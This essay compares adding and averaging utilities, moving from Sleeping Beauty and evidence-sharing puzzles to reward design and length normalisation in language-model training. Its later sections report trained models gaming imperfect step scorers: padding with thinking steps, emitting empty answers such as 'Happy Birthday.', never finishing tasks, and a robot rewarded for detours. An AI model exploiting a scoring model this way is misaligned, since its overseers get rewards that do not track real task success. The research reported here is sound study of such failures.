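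In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) reaches a credence of 1/3 in heads by supposing that Beauty has a lucid dream early each morning. In the dream she knows only that it is Monday or Tuesday, so the four combinations of day and coin are equally likely. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday. Three equally likely combinations remain, and the coin landed heads in one of them. A defender of 1/2 can reply that the dream makes Beauty's situation different from the original one, but Ackermans argues that the difference doesn't matter.

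### Adding or averaging over people

In 2025, Alexander Pruss published a series of arguments about combining accuracy across people, beginning with a case against adding in *Adding or averaging epistemic utilities?*. Suppose a woman and everyone else have credence 1/2 that there are 100 people besides her and 1/2 that there are only 10. She then finds evidence that lowers her credence in 100 to 0.4. If she shares it, the others will move to 0.4 too.

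| | Expected total inaccuracy of the others |
|---|---|
| Share | 0.4 × 100 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 10 × 0.16 = 15.36 |
| Conceal | 0.4 × 100 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 10 × 0.25 = 11.5 |

She does best to conceal the evidence, even though she thinks it points towards the truth. Sharing it misleads all the others if there are 100 of them, but helps only a few if there are 10. The long tails path misled the adder in the coin case for the same reason.

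Averaging leads her to conceal evidence in another case. Suppose she can reach only her nine neighbours. The ten of them may be the whole population, or there may also be 90 outsiders who already know the truth. Her evidence lowers her credence that the ten are everyone from 1/2 to 0.4. Her neighbours make up nine tenths of the average if the ten are everyone, but only nine hundredths if the outsiders exist. Their expected contribution to average inaccuracy is 0.138 if she shares the evidence and 0.104 if she doesn't.

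Pruss (2025), in *More on averaging to combine epistemic utilities*, applies averaging to a person's own beliefs. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that there are 10 people or 20. Her error has a weight of 1/10 in the average if there are 10 and 1/20 if there are 20, so under averaging her best credence that there are 10 is 2/3. If she repeats the calculation from 2/3, she gets 4/5, then 8/9, and eventually becomes almost certain that there are 10. If the possibilities are instead one person or n people, the first step raises her credence in one person from 1/2 to n/(n + 1), which is the averager's answer in the coin case. She could prevent further increases by calculating only once, from her original evidence, but even the first step is a mistake.

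In *Combining epistemic utilities*, Pruss (2025) adds that if there might be infinitely many people, a person's own credence makes no difference to the average on that hypothesis, so she might as well believe anything about it. He also rejects averaging people's credences first and scoring the result. Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 in something and nine others have 0.5, so the average is 0.52. Becoming certain would raise the average to 0.55, which she would consider better because it is closer to 0.7, but her certainty would be unjustified. Adding scores doesn't distort her credence in these cases, because the weight of her error doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Pruss calls adding the main alternative to averaging, although his first argument was against it.

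One can reply, with Kierland and Monton, that other people's accuracy has no bearing on what a person should believe. If that is right, the arguments about her own credence fail, but it remains open whether she should share evidence, which is a question about what to do. In a comment on Pruss's post, Schwarz doubted that any purely epistemic or rational norm requires people to inform others. Pruss answered that accuracy is worth having, so we have a moral reason to help others get it.

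If the reason is moral, honesty may outweigh it. A later example from Pruss supports this. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in past life on Mars meets someone with a credence of 0.4, and they still disagree after sharing all their evidence. The first person expects that she could make the other's credence more accurate by inventing an experiment that supports past life on Mars. The lie would still be wrong, and Pruss concludes that maximising other people's accuracy is the wrong aim.

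It also helps to judge a policy of sharing instead of a single disclosure. If the woman's evidence was equally likely to move her from 1/2 to 0.4 or to 0.6, always sharing gives each listener an expected inaccuracy of 0.24 whichever hypothesis is true, compared with 0.25 for never sharing. Both rules therefore rank always sharing above never sharing. But an adder would do even better by sharing only evidence for the larger population, unless the others know her policy and can draw conclusions from her silence.

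### Whether belief allows the same way out

None of these replies solves the coin case, where all the stages belong to one person. For practical choices, Schwarz avoids the faults of both rules by valuing whole sequences, but this doesn't seem to him to be an option for beliefs. The contrast is plausible, because a person may simply prefer a short happy life to a long dull one, but preferring one history of belief to another couldn't make a fair coin more likely to have landed heads. One could still value a history of belief as a whole, perhaps because it contains a discovery. But to recommend 1/2 in every version of the coin case, such a value would have to give the waking credence equal weight after heads and after tails, however long she lives and whenever she finds out.

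Scoring only the next stage meets that requirement and gives 1/2 in both versions. But it has the weakness Schwarz began with, which is that nobody has explained why accuracy should matter tomorrow but not the day after.

Another possibility is to stop choosing beliefs for their consequences. Schwarz mentions a bribe, like those Greaves discusses, in which a person will lose all her geographical knowledge tonight unless she becomes confident that the moon is made of cheese. If enough later accuracy is at stake, adding and averaging both favour accepting the bribe. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, rejects the idea that what we ought to believe depends on the value of the resulting states of mind, and compares that idea to ethical theories that permit implausible trade-offs. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*,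 note that Greaves and others have challenged the whole method of choosing beliefs as a means to accuracy.

Someone who believes only what her evidence supports wakes with a credence of 1/2 and turns down the bribe. But she can no longer use Greaves and Wallace's argument for conditionalising, which is that it will make her beliefs more accurate.

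## Long-run averages and trained agents

Over many weeks of Beauty's experiment, averaging gives nearly the same answer as adding. Very long paths also change what averaging recommends. On an endless path, an averager will give up the utility from any finite number of steps for a permanent improvement, however small.

### Valuing a path that never ends

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually want an agent to maximise its expected sum of rewards. But if an agent acts for ever, a reward of 5 at every step and a reward of 5.1 at every step both have an infinite sum, so the sum can't rank them. Two other measures can. With r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards at successive steps,

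total after n steps = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

discounted total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

long-run average = the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n as n grows.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A constant reward of r per step has a discounted total of r / (1 − γ). The long-run average is the limit of the average rule as paths get longer. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent takes the expected value of each measure.

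### Why exploring costs nothing in the long run

Suppose an agent gets 5 per step from a method it knows. It could instead spend 100 steps getting 0 while it learns a better method, which then yields 5.1 per step forever.

| | Keep the old method | Learn the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Total after 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 4,590 |
| Total after 5,100 steps | 25,500 | 25,500 |
| Total after 10,000 steps | 50,000 | 50,490 |
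| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | 500 | 187 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9999 | 50,000 | 50,493 |
| Long-run average | 5 | 5.1 |

The new method has the lower total until step 5,100, and an agent that discounts should learn it only if γ is above about 0.9998. The new method still has the higher long-run average, because the period of learning lowers the average after n steps by 510/n, which shrinks towards zero. It would have the higher long-run average even if learning took a million steps.

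The new method can raise the expected long-run average even if it probably won't work. If it has a 1% chance of yielding 5.1 and the agent otherwise goes back to 5, the expected long-run average is 5.001. The expected total takes 500,100 steps to catch up with the total from staying at 5.

This reverses the reluctance to observe that the averager showed on short paths. The patient refused her test because treatment helped at only one node. If what an agent learns adds g to each of the other nodes on its path, the change in its average approaches g as the path grows. Any observation with a lasting benefit is then worth making on a long enough path, however unpleasant it is at first. If the observation also causes dread that never fades, that dread has to be subtracted from g.

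The agent must also be able to recover from its experiments. If learning the new method carries a 2% risk of a breakdown that leaves the agent at 0 forever, the expected long-run average is 0.98 × 5.1 = 4.998, and the old method is better. An agent that maximizes the long-run average is therefore indifferent to temporary losses but not to permanent ones.

### Putting the cost back

Long-run averages ignore every finite stretch, which has awkward consequences. An agent that spends 100 steps at 0 and learns nothing has the same long-run average as one that gets 5 throughout. Learning the new method tomorrow gives the same average, 5.1, as learning it today, and this will still be true tomorrow. An agent that always puts it off by one more step gets 5 for ever, although no single delay lowers the average it can still achieve. Pitis's agent, which plays today and plans to work from tomorrow,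 ends up in a similar position because of how it discounts.

A finer criterion compares plans first by their long-run average and then by their bias, which is the sum of the differences between each reward and that average. This is another use of the moved zero point. Wasting 100 steps gives a bias of −500, compared with 0 for a steady 5, so the agent no longer wastes them. Learning the new method at once has a bias of −510. Waiting one step first lowers it to −510.1, because the agent earns 5 on that step instead of the long-run average of 5.1, so it should start immediately.

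Plans can also tie on bias. The rewards 4, 6, 5, 5, 5 and so on have the same average and the same bias as a steady 5. Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell, requires a plan to have the highest discounted total for every γ close enough to 1. Compared with a steady 5, the sequence that starts with 4 loses 1 at the first step and gains only γ at the second, so the steady 5 has the higher discounted total for any γ below 1.

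Neither criterion makes the agent refuse to learn the new method, since both consider temporary losses only when comparing plans with the same long-run average. If an agent will run for 5,000 steps, its designers need to use the total utility over those steps, or a discount factor that reflects the length of the run. Maximizing the long-run average would lead the agent to accept early losses for a later improvement even if 5,000 steps were too few to make up for them.

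### A constant added to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change how plans rank for an agent that never stops, because it raises every plan's long-run average by c and every discounted total by c / (1 − γ). But most training divides an agent's experience into episodes, and the agent can often influence when an episode ends. Adding c then changes the totals of paths of different lengths by different amounts, so it can change the ranking.

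Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention a simple way to write a goal as a reward. If the designers know what the agent should do in each state, they can set the reward to +1 for doing it and −1 for doing anything else. Whether this works depends on the zero point. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in six right actions. It can also take one wrong turn and then reach the charger in ten right actions, or it can wrongly switch itself off at the first step.

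| Reward for a right and a wrong action | Direct route | Detour | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 6 | **9** | −1 |
| 0 and −2 | **0** | −2 | −2 |
| −3 and −5 | −18 | −35 | **−5** |

Each row subtracts a constant from the row above, and each has a different best path, shown in bold. With the original rewards, the robot should make a mistake so it can collect more rewards for correct behaviour afterwards. With the lowest rewards, it should give up at once. An agent that averages over each episode takes the direct route in every row.

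Designers can encourage progress without favoring longer paths if they reward the change in some measure of closeness to the goal. As with the climb from 0 to 12, the sum of these rewards doesn't depend on the number of steps, so going round in circles adds nothing. If the measure has the same value at every possible end, adding these rewards doesn't change the ranking of paths from a given starting point.

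Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, describe how a subtraction of this kind went wrong when they trained language models to solve mathematics problems. A second model scored each step of a solution. In one version of the training, they subtracted from each step's score the average score per step of the other solutions to the same problem. A solution lost this average once for each of its steps, so if two solutions had equal total scores, the one with more steps ended up with less. The model being trained eventually wrote each solution as a single, very long step. They avoided the problem by using a baseline that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

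A deduction for length can also be deliberate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested several length controls, including one that gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a small amount for each token (a word or part of a word). The deduction is larger for questions the model usually gets right. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, the best version of one model trained this way scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a deduction. Very strong deductions also lowered accuracy, and in many of the comparisons accuracy was highest at an intermediate length.

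*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which agents never finish. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on 716 film-editing tasks, such as choosing, ordering and trimming shots for a trailer. In the basic version, the model learned only from a score for the finished work. In the second, another model also scored every turn. In the third, Zhao and colleagues phased out these turn scores between updates 20 and 30 of 50. They then tested each version four times on 81 tasks from other films.

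| | Final score only | With turn scores throughout | Turn scores phased out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result (untrained model: 0.284) | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Turns per attempt | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts cut off by a budget | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With turn scores throughout, the model kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before it delivered anything. From update 30 on, its turn scores kept rising while its results got worse. But it did better than the basic version on the longest tasks, which required adding sound and transitions (0.239 against 0.201), so it did learn something useful from the turn scores.

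A constant reward for each extra turn can't alone explain this, because Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's score with the average score at the same turn of other attempts at the task, which would have cancelled out any constant added to every score. They also used each score to adjust only its own turn, without adding the scores of later turns. They tentatively suggest that the turn scores encouraged inspection and reasoning, which helped at first, and that the model later overdid both. The experiment shows that rewarding good-looking steps can stop an agent from finishing, but it doesn't measure the effect of the zero point.

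### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

The choice between adding and averaging can arise in a language model's training objective, which determines which answers are best, and in its training signal, which determines how strongly each answer changes the model. Cheng and colleagues changed the objective by maximising the expected value of a solution's lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores.

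An example with invented scores shows why this matters. It includes averages for comparison, but the experiment tested only the sum and the minimum.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One mistake | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Same mistake, more preparation | six at 0.9, then 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.1 |

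The sum ranks the solutions with a mistake above the one without. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a few high-scoring steps can compensate for incorrect ones. Averaging doesn't fix this, because extra preparatory steps reduce the mistake's effect on the average. Only the minimum is unaffected by those steps.

The main experiment trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, with eight solutions to each problem at every attempt. When Cheng and colleagues added up the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. Steps in which the model thought about how to approach a problem tended to score well, while solution steps scored badly if they contained errors, so the model learned to think without solving anything. By training step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before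 training. When they used the minimum step score instead, training remained stable for over 200 steps.

| Training | Average accuracy reported |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Minimum of step scores | 49.3% |
| Correctness of final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The five benchmark scores listed for the minimum alone average 48.3%, not 49.3%, so it did about as well as training on correct final answers, though it reached that accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the two methods listed above it in the table scored 60%. The collapse of the sum is a much larger effect than any of these differences.

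The minimum also has a weakness, because leaving out a step can never lower it. At training step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to give empty or irrelevant answers, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." Cheng and colleagues blame the scoring model, which scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give such a step a high score even when nothing follows. Providing correct answers for a tenth of the problems mitigated this. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies a similar idea to training the scoring models, but still describes reinforcement learning with them as open to such exploitation.

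These results show that adding up scores from an imperfect judge can reward padding. They don't imply that one shouldn't add the true utilities of the steps, as when a person adds up the pleasures of her life, because then there is no scoring model to deceive.

### Dividing by the length of an answer

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a division by length in the training signal of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. In the setup studied, a model writes several answers to a question and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. It divides each answer's effect by the number of tokens in that answer.

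Suppose a group has two right answers, each with an effect of +1, and two wrong ones, each with an effect of −1. The last column divides each effect by the same constant, here 1,000.

| Answer | Tokens | Effect per token, GRPO | Effect per token, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | +0.005 | +0.001 |
| Right | 800 | +0.00125 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | 200 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 800 | −0.00125 | −0.001 |

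Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty that each token of the short one gets. The model therefore tends towards longer answers when it is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. This resembles the average rule's treatment of lives, where more stages can dilute a bad one. But the objective here is still the expected reward, which is 0 for both wrong answers, so it doesn't rank the long one higher. Dividing by length only distorts how the model learns from them.

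Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with a second division that gives more weight to very easy or very hard questions. They called the result Dr. GRPO and compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Answers grew longer under both methods as rewards rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after rewards began rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on five benchmarks. Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by length. Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of an older method, PPO, and found that all of them divided by answer length even though PPO's formula doesn't.

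Other work supports the direction of the effect but differs on its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias and finds that a simpler training method produces longer answers when it uses both right and wrong answers than when it uses only right ones. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias doesn't matter much in GRPO, because the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance, but matters more in a related method called GSPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) uses Liu and colleagues' correction to repeat a comparison of right and wrong answers as training material, and finds the same performance trends.

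Nohara and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on how much a model's answers to the same question vary in length. They compared GRPO's division with dividing by the number of tokens in the whole group, which makes every token in the group count equally. With GRPO's division, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained unstably and its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained stably. The standard deviation of answer length for the same question was 1.10 times the mean for the first model and 0.45 times for the second, which had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. If all answers to a question have about the same length, dividing by length gives them about the same weight, much as adding and averaging agree on paths of equal length. Two models are not enough to rule out other explanations.

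A guide for practitioners, *What Broke & Why* (2026), gives the opposite advice. It attributes the length bias to counting every token equally, and recommends dividing by each answer's length if answers grow while accuracy stays flat. The guide is right that if every token in the table's group counts equally, an answer of 800 tokens has four times the effect of one with 200. But the longer answer also contains four times as many choices, and to increase the expected reward, training has to adjust each of them by the full difference between the answer's reward and the average. The guide also describes a long wrong answer as spreading its penalty thinly over many tokens, but that happens when one divides by the answer's own length, the step that Liu and colleagues removed.

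In practice, stability may matter as much as bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) reports that counting all tokens equally led to faster and steadier training than averaging within each answer first, although it departed from the standard formula in that setting. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that omit the division.

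### Totals and averages in preference training

Dividing by length can also change the objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. It gives each token an implicit reward, which is the logarithm of the token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model. Training widens the gap between the preferred answer's reward and the other answer's. Standard DPO adds up the rewards of an answer's tokens, while a length-normalised version averages them.

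| | Tokens | Reward per token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 300 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Other answer | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 |

The model already ranks the preferred answer higher by the sum but lower by the average, so training has more to correct under the average. Here each token is a node with its own utility, and the two versions are the total and average rules.

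*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses the average because the gap between two sums partly reflects how long the answers are. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) argues for the sum. It objects that dividing by length makes the model maximise the average reward per token, even if that reduces the total, and in its experiments doing so significantly lowered scores on two benchmarks. However, it notes that dividing by length also weakens the term that keeps the trained model close to the original one, so the lower scores may have more than one cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that averaging makes it harder for a model to gain by changing the length of its answers, but can make it worse at following instructions. It adds that the sum is more common in production.
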